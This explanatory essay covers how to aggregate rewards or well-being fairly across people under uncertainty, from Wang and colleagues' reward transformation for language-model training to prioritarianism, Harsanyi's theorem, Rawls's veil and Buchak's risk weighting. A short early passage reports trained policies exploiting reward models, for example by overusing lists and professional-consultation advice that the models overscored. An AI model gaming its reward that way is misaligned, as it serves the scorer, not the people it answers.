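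Wang and colleagues combine goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness by adding the transformed scores. If the judgements are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. A response with a 90% chance of being good on each of two goals then ranks above one with chances of 45% and 99%, because it is about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both. Adding the raw scores would rank them equally.

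If the scores belonged to Ann and Bob, the same sum would look like a compromise between inequality aversion and efficiency, with the reference determining the balance. With a reference of 6, option D (5 for each) beats option A (9 and 3), with a sum of −2.63 against −3.10. With a reference of 9, A wins with −6.70 against −8.04, because both options then lie mostly on the straight part of the curve.

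This function's curvature relative to its slope, −φ″/φ′, equals the probability that the response is good. An error with variance σ² therefore has about the same effect as lowering the reward by σ²/4 at the reference, by nearly σ²/2 far above it, and by almost nothing far below it.

Whether noise raises or lowers a person's weight depends on which side of the reference they are on. One point above the reference, the slope is 0.27, and errors of plus or minus 2 points raise its average to 0.39. One point below, the same errors lower it from 0.73 to 0.61. So if Bob is below the reference and his reward estimate is noisy, the noise reduces his priority.

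The reference has to vary by prompt, because comparisons between responses to one prompt don't show how scores compare across prompts. Wang and colleagues used stock refusals as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. The transformation did worse than raw scores when all prompts shared one reference.

With the varying reference, it outperformed raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate evaluator models. The trained policies also used fewer lists and advised consulting a professional less often, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

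Their scores had fewer very low and very high values, which Wang and colleagues attribute to fewer neglected prompts and less exploitation of the reward model. The scores came from the same reward models that guided the training, so their spread reflects the models' errors as well as the quality of the responses. Someone who saw only the narrower spread might credit it to inequality aversion.

### Priority for people that made no visible difference

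Wang and colleagues contrast their goal with that of Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), who used concave functions to balance people's interests. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker's team had small groups of people in the UK write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement.

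To choose a statement, Bakker and colleagues used Atkinson's equivalent to combine the predicted scores, which they assumed were comparable between people. They compared three settings: the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. The participants then rated the chosen statements, so the researchers could check whether each rule did best by its own standard.

The statements chosen by the minimum did not raise the agreement of the least satisfied member. The only difference larger than chance was that statements chosen by the mean did better by the egalitarian standard than those chosen by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the rules overlap, since choosing by the mean already raised the lowest ratings.

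Noise in the predictions could add to this. Suppose one statement is truly worth 5 to each of four people and another is worth 4, and every prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing by the mean picks the better statement about 92% of the time, because the errors partly cancel, while choosing by the minimum picks it about 84% of the time. When the same statements are best both on average and for the least satisfied person, choosing by the mean can therefore serve that person better than choosing by the minimum, which is designed to protect them. Bakker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

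### Training for the noisiest group

Worst-group training has a similar problem even with unlimited data, because some groups are less predictable than others. Suppose the members of one group choose between responses at random, while those of another choose the same response 90% of the time. Even the best possible reward model will have an average loss of about 0.69 on the first group and 0.33 on the second. A method that always trains on the group with the highest loss will concentrate on the first group, even though there is nothing to learn from random choices.

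The problem becomes extreme when the adversary may pick any set of examples above a minimum size. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024) note in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* that at some critical size, the best defence is a classifier that gives every answer the same probability. For a reward model, that would mean scoring all responses equally. Their objective mixes the worst-case loss with the average loss in proportions the designer chooses.

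Worst-group training may also bring little benefit in ordinary use. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. Ensembles of decision trees trained only for average performance matched or beat the methods designed to protect the worst-off group, even on that group's accuracy. The study covered tabular data, where tree ensembles are especially strong, and did not isolate the effect of noise.

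*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes measuring each group's regret instead of its loss. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve for that group, so it excludes the part of the loss that comes from unpredictability.

Their example has a steady group, whose value is always 0.1, and a noisy group, whose value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single estimate has to serve both, and the loss is the squared error. Only two estimates are available:

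| Estimate | Loss, steady group | Loss, noisy group | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The true averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so 0.3 is the better compromise, and minimising the worst regret selects it. Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6 because this slightly reduces the noisy group's loss, even though nearly all of that loss is unavoidable.

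Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which minimizing the worst regret seems to lead to a bad choice. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 for two groups, and another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The lowest achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the worst regret is 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second. The rule therefore selects the first model, which gives the second group a loss of 0.9 instead of 0.4 and benefits the first group only negligibly.

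The lowest achievable loss is also an estimate. With little data, a model can fit the errors in a group's data, which makes this loss look too low and the group's regret too high. Agarwal and Zhang offer a version that divides each group's regret by a larger number when the data are less informative about that group. Computation is another obstacle. To keep the computing error as small as the statistical error, their guarantee requires the number of training rounds to be the square of the number of examples, or 100 million rounds for 10,000 examples.

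Regret also leaves out disadvantages that no available response can remove, which an inequality-averse designer may want to count. Suppose the only two responses give Ann 7 and Bob 3, or Ann 9 and Bob 2. Bob can't get more than 3, so his regret is 0 under the first response and 1 under the second. Ann's regret is 2 under the first and 0 under the second. Minimising the worst regret selects the second response, which leaves Bob with 2, while maximin selects the first. Regret excludes Bob's poor prospects for the same reason it excludes the unpredictable part of data, which is that nobody can avoid the loss.

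## Should priority be applied before or after averaging over uncertainty?

A designer who applies a concave function to each of Bob's possible scores and then averages the results lowers Bob's overall score because he may be badly off. The designer could instead average the possible scores first and then apply the function. Uncertainty about Bob would then not lower his overall score, and the function would respond only to the gap between his expected score and Ann's.

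Economists call applying priority before averaging the ex post approach, and applying it after averaging the ex ante approach. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, warn that the names can mislead, because a planner uses either approach before anyone knows the outcome. They describe the planner as caring about "equality of prospects" under the ex ante approach and "prospects for equality" under the ex post approach.

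### Three orders of calculation

As before, x_im is person i's score under model m, p_m is the probability of that model, and φ is the concave function. Each person has equal weight. The designer can choose between three rules:

- Ex ante priority averages each person's scores over the models, applies φ to each average, and then averages across people: mean_i φ(Σ_m p_m x_im).
- Ex post priority applies φ to every score and then averages over people and models: Σ_m p_m mean_i φ(x_im).
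- The expected equally distributed equivalent replaces the distribution under each model with its equally distributed equivalent, then averages these over the models: Σ_m p_m φ⁻¹(mean_i φ(x_im)). The economist Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposed this rule.

Applying φ⁻¹ to the first two results turns them back into points without changing any ranking. Ex post priority then becomes the pooled rule, the generalised mean over every person-and-model cell. With φ(u) = −1/u, the options have these values:

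| Option | Ex ante priority | Ex post priority | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unequal, certain) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B (equal, uncertain) | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| C (unequal, uncertain) | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| D (equal, certain) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rules agree on A and D because neither option involves uncertainty. In C, Ann and Bob each average 6 across the models, so they are equal under ex ante priority. Fleurbaey's rule measures inequality within each model, where one person gets 9 and the other gets 3.

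Only Fleurbaey's rule separates B from C. Each person has an even chance of 9 or 3 in both options, and the other two rules depend only on those individual chances. Fleurbaey thinks a planner should also care whether people's fortunes move together. He imagines a hazard that might kill two people. It could be certain to kill exactly one of them, give each an independent 50% risk of death, or kill both or neither with equal probability. The expected number of deaths is one in every case, but his rule ranks the first case as the worst and the third as the least bad. If a victim scores 3 and a survivor 9, the three cases have values of 4.5, 5.25 and 6 under his rule.

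Many people would rank these cases the other way because they most want to avoid a catastrophe that strikes everyone. Fleurbaey suggests that they are worried about later generations, who might never exist after a real catastrophe. His model already counts everyone affected, so that worry should not change the ranking.

### A gamble that everyone would take

Ex post priority ranks D above B, although Ann and Bob each have an expected score of 6 under B and only 5 under D. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify such paternalism when Ann and Bob always get the same score.

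Ex post priority can even prefer an unequal certain outcome to an equal gamble that gives each person a higher expected score. If Ann got 5.5 and Bob 5 for certain, the rule would value the result at about 5.24 and prefer it to B.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, accepts this kind of choice. In one of his cases, Tom and Ted are either both very badly off, at level 10, or both very well off, at level 80, with equal probability. A stranger can choose a plan that raises them by 10 points if they are badly off or one that raises them by 11 points if they are well off. The second plan has the higher expected benefit, but Parfit favours the first because it would help them when they need it more. He argues that a plan that is worse for people in expectation can still turn out better for them, as the first plan would here if and only if Tom and Ted are badly off.

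Parfit gives a similar example in which either everyone will suffer greatly or everyone will be happy. He would rather relieve the suffering than add slightly more to the happiness. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve replied that this judgement may reflect a special concern about suffering rather than priority for people whose lives are going worse overall. The judgement is therefore weaker evidence for choosing D over B, where the scores measure overall well-being.

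### Worse whichever model is right

Ex ante priority has the opposite problem. It picks C over D because each person expects 6 from C and only 5 from D. But if model 1 is right, C gives Ann 9 and Bob 3, which scores 4.5 under the same rule, while D gives them 5 each and scores 5. If model 2 is right, Ann and Bob swap outcomes under C and the scores stay the same. A designer who knew which model was right would therefore choose D in either case.

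Fleurbaey illustrates this with climate change. Suppose it could either benefit people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. Both outcomes would be distributed much worse than if there were no climate change. If nobody's expected well-being falls, ex ante priority counts climate change as harmless, even though the same rule would count either outcome as harmful if it were certain.

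The principle at stake is dominance, which holds that if one option is better in every possible state of the world, it is better overall. Fleurbaey defends it by imagining an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows every fact. The planner would want to follow this adviser's recommendation. When one option is better in every state, the planner can work out that recommendation without knowing which state is real.

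A system that uses ex ante priority can also reverse its own choices. Suppose it picks C, then learns which model is right, and can still switch to D. Under either model, C now scores 4.5 and D scores 5, so it switches. Ann and Bob are then certain to end with 5 each, although sticking with C would have given each of them an expected 6. Gustafsson (2022) argues more generally, in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, that ex ante priority can recommend sequences of choices that worsen everyone's expectations. This is a problem for ex ante priority because its main attraction is that it respects those expectations.

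The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal suggested letting later decisions depend on the past. The system would already have given Ann and Bob equal prospects, so it would have no need to equalise them again and would stay with C. This removes the inconsistency over time, but C's distribution is still worse than D's whichever model is right.

### How Fleurbaey's rule avoids both problems

Fleurbaey derives his rule from dominance and two weak forms of the Pareto principle, which lets unanimous preferences decide. One applies when nothing is uncertain. The other applies when everyone is sure to get the same score as everyone else, and it tells the planner to follow their shared expected well-being. For option C, the derivation runs as follows:

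1. Under model 1, a distribution of 9 and 3 is as good as 4.5 each. The same is true under model 2.
2. By dominance, the planner can replace both distributions with 4.5 each without making the option better or worse.
3. Ann and Bob now always have the same score, so the planner uses its expected value, which is 4.5.

The same steps give 6 for option B, because the distributions are already equal and the equivalents are 9 and 3.

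This rule picks D over C, so it too can override unanimous prospects. Fleurbaey defends the choice by appealing to what people would want if they were informed. Whichever model is right, one person gets 3 in C and, knowing this, would prefer D. The planner already knows that there is such a person, and discovering the right model would only reveal who it is. In B, the planner doesn't know whether anyone will end up with 3, so Fleurbaey's defence supports D over C but not D over B.

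The larger drawback of Fleurbaey's rule is that it violates separability, the principle that people whom a choice does not affect should not influence it. Suppose a system can give Ann either a sure utility of 5 or an even chance of 9 or 3, and nothing it does affects Bob. With φ(u) = −1/u, Fleurbaey's rule favors the sure 5 if Bob's utility is 2 and the gamble if it is 5. Bob's utility makes no difference under ex ante priority, which favors the gamble, or ex post priority, which favors the sure 5.

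The unaffected people might include past generations. It seems odd that a decision about future risks should depend on how well the dead lived, and a planner may not know this. If the planner leaves the dead out, the evaluation changes as people die.

Fleurbaey shows that this cost is hard to avoid. Consider three options:

| Option | Ann, model 1 | Bob, model 1 | Ann, model 2 | Bob, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
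| Both safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ann gambles alone | 9.1 | 6 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Both gamble together | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If unaffected people don't matter, Ann's gamble is better than safety, because she expects 6.1 and Bob loses nothing. Safety is better than the joint gamble, from which each expects 5.95, so Ann's gamble should be better than the joint one. But Ann's gamble has a lower equally distributed equivalent than the joint gamble under both model 1 (about 7.23 versus 7.4) and model 2 (about 4.09 versus 4.5), so dominance requires the opposite ranking.

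Any degree of inequality aversion can produce such a conflict. Fleurbaey proves that a planner who keeps dominance, and lets a group facing an equal risk decide for itself when nobody else is affected, must rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected well-being, and so cannot be inequality-averse.

Choosing a different equally distributed equivalent reduces the problem. Suppose the planner gives the lower score a weight of three quarters and the higher score a weight of one quarter. The four options still get 4.5, 6, 4.5 and 5, but Bob's level now affects the choice about Ann's gamble only if some outcomes would put her above him and others below. With Bob at 2 or 10, the rule accepts her gamble, and with Bob at 5 it picks the sure 5. Fleurbaey finds this remaining dependence on Bob's level less troubling than it first appears. Applied to generations, the rule would let people take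 risks freely as long as they could not fall below their ancestors, which resembles familiar principles of sustainability.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The conflict between these rules goes back to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, state its two premises:

1. Every individual, and also a social observer who judges on behalf of everyone, ranks uncertain options by expected utility.
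2. Whenever every individual prefers one option to another, the observer prefers it too. This is the ex ante Pareto principle.

By the theorem, the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant. A utility function here is one whose expected value represents someone's preferences among gambles. If utility also measures well-being, as assumed in the example of Ann and Bob, and both people get equal weight, the observer must rank the options by expected total well-being, so A, B and C tie and D comes last.

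An inequality-averse designer who accepts that measure of well-being has to reject one of the premises:

| Rule | Observer maximises expected utility | Unanimous prospects decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante priority | No | Yes |
| Ex post priority | Yes | No |
| Fleurbaey's rule | Yes | Only in restricted cases, such as when everyone shares the same outcome |

Ex ante priority conflicts with the first premise. It assigns a value of 4.5 to both option A and its mirror image, in which Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 9. Option C is an even chance of the two, so an observer who maximised expected utility would also value it at 4.5, but ex ante priority values it at 6.

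Adler and Sanchirico prove that every inequality-averse formula, applied ex post, conflicts with the second premise in some situation. They conclude that planners who judge policies only by well-being and care about equality should use the ex post approach and give up ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, describe a choice between three evils: irrationality, paternalism and non-separability. They relax Harsanyi's assumptions by letting a person's final situation depend on what might have happened and by no longer requiring individuals to maximise expected utility. This makes more rules possible, but the basic dilemma remains.

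All three rules in the example also need a probability for each reward model. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider cases without agreed probabilities and find that a planner's views about distribution can then affect how the planner handles ambiguity. They tentatively suggest combining people's beliefs first, separately from their preferences.

### Does a fair chance count?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's observer ignores fairness. Bob is certain to get 3 in A, but in C he has an even chance of getting 9 instead. The total is the same, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. Diamond thought C was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Ex ante priority also ranks C higher, valuing it at 6 and A at 4.5, whereas ex post priority and Fleurbaey's rule value both at 4.5.

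The philosopher John Broome replied that fairness can be part of a person's well-being. Losing a fair draw may be less bad for Bob than never having had a chance. If so, his well-being should not be listed as 3 in both options. If a fair chance adds half a point to the loser's well-being, C gives one person 9 and the other 3.5. Its equally distributed equivalent is 5.04, so Fleurbaey's rule would prefer C to both A and D. Fleurbaey adopts Broome's assumption but admits that a complete theory should state its fairness requirements openly.

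The strength of Diamond's objection depends on where the even odds come from. If the system tosses a coin, Bob could win. If the odds only express ignorance about which reward model is right, and model 1 is right, Bob was always going to get 3. Some people think being equally likely to be the favoured person is close enough to a fair chance. Parfit points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to a rescuer who saves the richer of two people in the hope of a reward, because the poorer person never had a chance. Similarly, a designer's uncertainty about which of two people a response will favour is not the same as a lottery between them.

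### One person alone

Suppose the system's choice affects only Ann, and it can give her a sure 5 or an even chance of 9 or 3. If we ignore everyone else, the gamble is worth 6 under both ex ante priority and Fleurbaey's rule, so the system takes it. Under ex post priority the gamble is worth 4.5, so the system chooses the sure 5. A function meant to give priority to worse-off people then makes the system risk-averse on Ann's behalf, even though her scores already measure how good each outcome is for her.

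*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) presents an influential objection to prioritarianism based on cases like the following. A person will develop either a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the day, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. The two are equally likely, and she must choose a treatment before she knows which she will have. One treatment would make the very severe impairment somewhat less severe, and the other would cure the slight one. She is indifferent between them because they offer her the same expected benefit.

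Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger deciding for her, without considering anyone else, could reasonably be indifferent too. But a prioritarian who applies priority ex post must prefer the treatment for the very severe impairment. If half of a large group will develop the very severe impairment and the other half the slight one, Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree that the stranger should treat the people who will be worse off. They object that prioritarianism gives the same answer in both cases for the same reason.

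Their second argument allows some extra caution about a lone person but insists that conflicts between people deserve more. Suppose someone at level 6 has an even chance of rising to 8.1 or falling to 4, unless a stranger intervenes to keep her at 6. In a two-person version, both start at 6. There is an even chance that the first will rise to 8.1 while the second falls to 4, and otherwise neither changes. The table gives the value of not intervening, to compare with 6:

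| Rule | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante priority | 6.05 | 5.85 |
| Ex post priority | 5.36 | 5.66 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 6.05 | 5.68 |

Ex ante priority and Fleurbaey's rule accept the gamble when the same person faces the possible gain and the possible loss, but intervene when the loss would fall on somebody else. Ex post priority intervenes in both cases, though it would accept the gamble in both if the possible gain were large enough to take someone above 12. It always treats the two cases alike because the transformed gain and loss are the same whoever receives them.

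Otsuka and Voorhoeve say that this ignores the separateness of persons. The lone person risks a loss for the sake of her own possible gain, so if she loses, the stranger can justify the choice to her by pointing to the chance she had of gaining. The stranger can't give this justification in the two-person case, because the person who may lose has no chance of gaining.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that prioritarianism does take the separateness of persons seriously, since on that view a small gain to a well-off person does not outweigh a slightly smaller loss to a badly off one. He thinks the real complaint is about the unity of the individual, the fact that one person's possible losses and gains belong to the same life. He doubts this is decisive. Surveys support Otsuka and Voorhoeve's judgement about the group, but in the research they cite on the lone person,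 participants rated health conditions rather than choosing a treatment for someone else. Porter finds it plausible to protect the lone person from the worse outcome.

Porter also gives a case in which a gamble can be good for a person on average without necessarily being just. Emma deserves ten years in prison for killing someone, but a judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. Emma herself faces both the possible loss and the possible gain, and the gamble lowers her expected sentence to seven and a half years. Someone who believes in deserved punishment would still impose the ten years. Similarly, a prioritarian who thinks justice should protect people from bad outcomes can decline a gamble that is good for a person on average. The analogy shows that this position is coherent, but it doesn't show that a stranger should adopt it.

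Parfit replies mainly by comparing the lone person with someone in a case like C. In one of his examples, either Tom is very badly off and Ted very well off, or the reverse. Otsuka would give the smaller benefit to whoever is badly off, even though this lowers the expected benefit to both. But Tom's prospects are the same as if he were the only person affected. If Tom could justly complain about losing the smaller benefit when Ted is also affected, Parfit sees no reason why the same complaint should fail when Tom is the only one affected.

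Fleurbaey's reasoning about information gives a possible reason. When Tom and Ted's fortunes are opposed, the planner knows that one of them will be badly off. When only Tom is involved, the planner doesn't know whether anyone will be. Parfit rejects a similar answer, arguing that if an act is right because it will certainly do more good, an even chance of doing the same good should also favour it. His argument holds if priority depends only on each person's level, but not if the planner also cares about how the levels compare within each possible outcome.

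Parfit also offers a more practical defence. People often think it wrong to take a risk on someone else's behalf, even one that person could reasonably choose to take. A doctor treating an unconscious patient might therefore guard against the worst result, even if this lowers the expected benefit. If the patient is awake and prefers the gamble, Parfit would respect that preference. Rabinowicz had already accepted in *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002) that prudence and prioritarian morality can conflict in such cases, but he did not treat the conflict with each person's expected good as a reason to abandon priority.

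Parfit answers the argument about two people by letting priority depend on how well off people can expect to be, as well as on how well off they are. This gives extra weight to people whose prospects are poor, so he can reject the two-person gamble while accepting the one-person gamble. It also supports tossing a coin when a doctor can save only one of two people, since the toss gives both the same life expectancy.

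Mixed rules of this sort can have the faults of both approaches. A rule that takes the midpoint of the ex ante and ex post values gives B and C 5.25 each. It ranks C above D, although D is better under either model. It also ranks a sure 5.5 above B, although each person expects 6 from B. Fleurbaey makes this objection to earlier mixed rules in economics, and it also applies to Parfit's version unless he restricts when expectations count.

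### Priority can make a planner less cautious

Priority makes a planner more cautious when applied ex post, but can make the planner less cautious when applied ex ante. Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, study a planner who divides a cake of unknown size between two generations. The first generation takes its share before anyone knows the size and the second gets whatever is left, so leaving more for the second is a precaution.

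Suppose the cake is equally likely to be 8 or 16, well-being is the square root of consumption, and φ(u) = −1/u. The first generation's best share is then:

| Rule | First generation's share |
|---|---|
| Total expected well-being | 5.1 |
| Ex ante priority | 5.4 |
| Ex post priority | 4.7 |

A utilitarian planner, who maximises total expected well-being, leaves enough that the second generation's expected well-being is higher than the first's. Ex ante priority treats the first generation as worse off and gives it more, so the second bears more of the risk. Ex post priority gives extra weight to the possibility that the cake is small, so it leaves more. Adler and Treich prove that ex ante priority never leaves more than the utilitarian rule if people's aversion to a fixed-size risk falls as they become richer, as is usually assumed. Ex post priority usually leaves more than the utilitarian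 rule, though this depends on further properties of the two functions.

### The same choice in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each person or group requires the same decision. A designer can average each person's return over runs of the policy and then transform the averages (scalarised expected returns), or transform the returns from each run and then average (expected scalarised returns). *MaxMin-RLHF* uses the first order because it averages each group's reward over prompts and responses before taking the minimum.

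The order matters for the same reason that it matters whether a pessimist takes the worst reward model for each response or for the whole policy. Suppose a policy can give Ann 9 and Bob 3, the reverse, or 5 each. If priority is applied after averaging, the policy maximises the lower of their two average rewards, so it chooses between the first two responses with equal probability and each person averages 6. If priority is applied before averaging, the policy maximises the average of the lower reward, so it always gives them 5 each. When rewards build up over a long interaction, applying priority before averaging also requires the policy to track what each person has already received, because that affects how much a further point is worth.

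Diamond's argument applies more directly to the policy's random choice than to the designer's uncertainty about which reward model is right, because only the random choice is a real lottery. How often the same people use the system also matters. If Ann and Bob each receive thousands of responses whose benefits add up, both will average close to 6, but if they each receive only one, somebody gets 3.

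## Is priority for the worse off a form of caution?

Option A gives Ann 9 and Bob 3, and neither number is in doubt. But for someone who doesn't know whether they are Ann or Bob, A is a gamble between 9 and 3, while D guarantees 5. If they chose D out of caution, they would also be choosing the more equal distribution.

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls named this device the veil of ignorance. People behind the veil don't know their class, talents or aims in life, so they can't favour themselves, and the arrangement they would rationally choose ought to be fair to everyone. If the argument works, giving priority to the worse off is a form of caution about who one will turn out to be.

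### Equal chances or the worst case

John Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1953, two years before his aggregation theorem. His impartial observer has an equal chance of being each member of society. An observer who maximises expected utility then ranks societies by their average utility. Option A averages 6 and D averages 5, so the observer picks A.

Rawls thought that people behind the veil could not assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. They would therefore use maximin and choose D, the arrangement whose worst position is best.

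Ignorance of the odds is only part of Rawls's case. Buchak (2017) explains in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls set two further conditions for using maximin. People must care little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and the other options must carry a risk of ending up far below it. The choice between A and D may meet both conditions if a score of 5 means a decent life and 3 means destitution, but it doesn't if even 3 is comfortable.

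In 1975 Harsanyi replied, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, that maximin is an unreasonable way to choose. Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or fly to an excellent one in Chicago. If the dull job is worth 3, the good job 9 and a crash 0, and one flight in a million crashes, the Chicago job has an expected value of about 8.99999. Someone following maximin would still take the dull job, because the plane might crash.

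This refutes maximin as a general rule, but Rawls proposed it only under certain conditions, which don't hold here because the traveller knows the odds and has a lot to gain. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree instead about how to choose when the odds are unknown. Harsanyi thought a rational person could always assign probabilities, and that someone with no reason to expect one position rather than another should treat them as equally likely.

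Rawls also gave a reason for maximin that doesn't depend on risk. He thought it was too much to ask the worst-off people to accept less so that people who already have more can gain. Someone who gives priority to the worse off for this reason isn't acting out of caution.

### Buchak's middle position

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but replaces expected utility. In her theory, a rational person can give less weight to a benefit the less likely it is. If the possible utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

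REU = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is zero for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts and the formula becomes maximin.

Buchak's example of a cautious person has r(p) = p². Behind the veil, that person is sure of at least 3 from option A and has a 50% chance of 6 more. A is therefore worth 3 + 0.5² × 6 = 4.5, which is less than the 5 from D. Giving Bob's score a weight of three quarters and Ann's a weight of one quarter produces the same result.

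The rule works the same way for larger groups. Suppose one policy leaves 20% of people at 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, while another puts everyone at 4. The unequal policy has a slightly higher average, 4.01. With r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.10, so the equal policy is better.

Buchak calls the resulting view relative prioritarianism because a person's weight depends on their rank. As long as Bob is worse off than Ann, a small benefit to him counts three times as much as the same benefit to her, whether he is at 3 or at 8.9. An ordinary prioritarian, who uses a concave function, would count the two benefits almost equally once Bob reached 8.9.

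People differ in how much risk they accept, so Buchak needs a reason to choose one function r. She starts from decisions made for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. In her example, an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be caused by a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Someone could reasonably choose heat for themselves, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for the acquaintance.

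She concludes that we should choose for others with the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless we know their own. Behind the veil, this principle determines how much weight each person gets, so a less cautious default would give less priority to the worse off. Real people tend to overweight small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes. If people behind the veil did the same, they would give extra weight to the best off as well as the worst off.

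The economist John Quiggin had earlier considered applying a formally similar theory to choices behind the veil of ignorance. He interpreted the weights as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs that depart from the known probabilities, and saw no reason why such weights should settle questions of distribution. Buchak agrees that mistaken beliefs shouldn't settle those questions. Her argument works only if r is a legitimate attitude towards odds that the person judges correctly.

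### When the outcomes are uncertain too

Buchak's argument covers distributions that are certain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, asks what her view implies when nobody knows which distribution will result. The person behind the veil then doesn't know who they are or which state of the world is real. There are three ways to apply the weights:

- ex post, across people in each state and then across states
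- ex ante, across states for each person and then across people
- veiled, across every combination of person and state at once

With a single concave function, all three give the pooled rule. With rank weights they can differ, because a score's weight depends on which other scores it is ranked against. The table shows Nebel's examples with his numbers divided by four. The states are two equally likely reward models, and r(p) = p².

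| Option | Ann, model 1 | Bob, model 1 | Ann, model 2 | Bob, model 2 | Ex post | Ex ante | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| F | 6 | 8 | 14 | 8 | 7.25 | 8 | 7.5 |
| G | 13 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 7.88 | 7.88 | 8 |

The ex post version ranks E above H, even though each person has better chances in H, whatever their attitude to risk. Ann gets 8 or 15 in H, compared with 8 or 14 in E, and Bob gets 7 or 8, compared with 6 or 8. H ranks lower because of a risk to society that neither person faces. The value of its distribution could be 7.25 or 9.75, depending on the model, while the value of E's is 8 under either model.

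The ex ante version ranks F above H, but H has the better distribution whichever model is right. If model 1 is right, H gives the two people 8 and 7, while F gives them 8 and 6. If model 2 is right, H gives them 15 and 8, while F gives them 14 and 8.

Nebel argues that the veil leads to the veiled version, because a person behind it cares only about what they might get and how likely it is, and so has no reason to deal with one kind of ignorance before the other. This version ranks G above both E and F. But E's distribution is worth 8 under either model, compared with 7.75 for G. By Buchak's own cautious standard, F is worth 8 to both Ann and Bob, while G is worth 7.75 to each. The veiled version can therefore rank a distribution higher even though it is worse under both models, and its ranking can go against a preference that everyone shares.

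That is awkward for Buchak, who wants a policy to be justifiable to each person. She could use rank weights across people and a plain average across models, which would put H first with 8.5. But she would then be treating the two kinds of ignorance differently, and Nebel proves that with rank weights across people, dominance and respect for unanimous preferences still conflict in some cases.

### Doubtful odds behind the veil

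Buchak's person behind the veil knows the odds exactly, and Rawls's knows nothing about them. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) considers someone who has some idea of the odds but isn't sure of them.

Stefánsson compares two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You might be 50% confident of heads in both cases and still prefer to bet on the fair coin. He interprets this preference as risk aversion about chances. Suppose you value no chance of a prize at 0, a 50% chance at 7 and certainty at 10. The fair coin is worth 7 to you. The other coin gives you either no chance or certainty, which you consider equally likely, so it is worth only 5.

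If this attitude is reasonable, Buchak's principle of caution implies that people behind the veil should have it. It also changes what they think about distribution. To someone behind the veil, a society in which half the people are well off offers a 50% chance of being well off. If chances matter in themselves, the value of being well off depends on how many others are well off too. The value of a distribution D becomes

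α₁ × u(X₁ and D) + α₂ × u(X₂ and D) + …

where α₁ is the share of people in group X₁, and u(X₁ and D) is the value of being in that group when D is the distribution. In Stefánsson's example, lives in two groups have utilities of 9 and 4 when nothing is said about the distribution. In a society split evenly between the groups, they count for 3 and 2, so the society is worth 2.5. If everyone were in the better-off group, each of those lives would count for more than 3.

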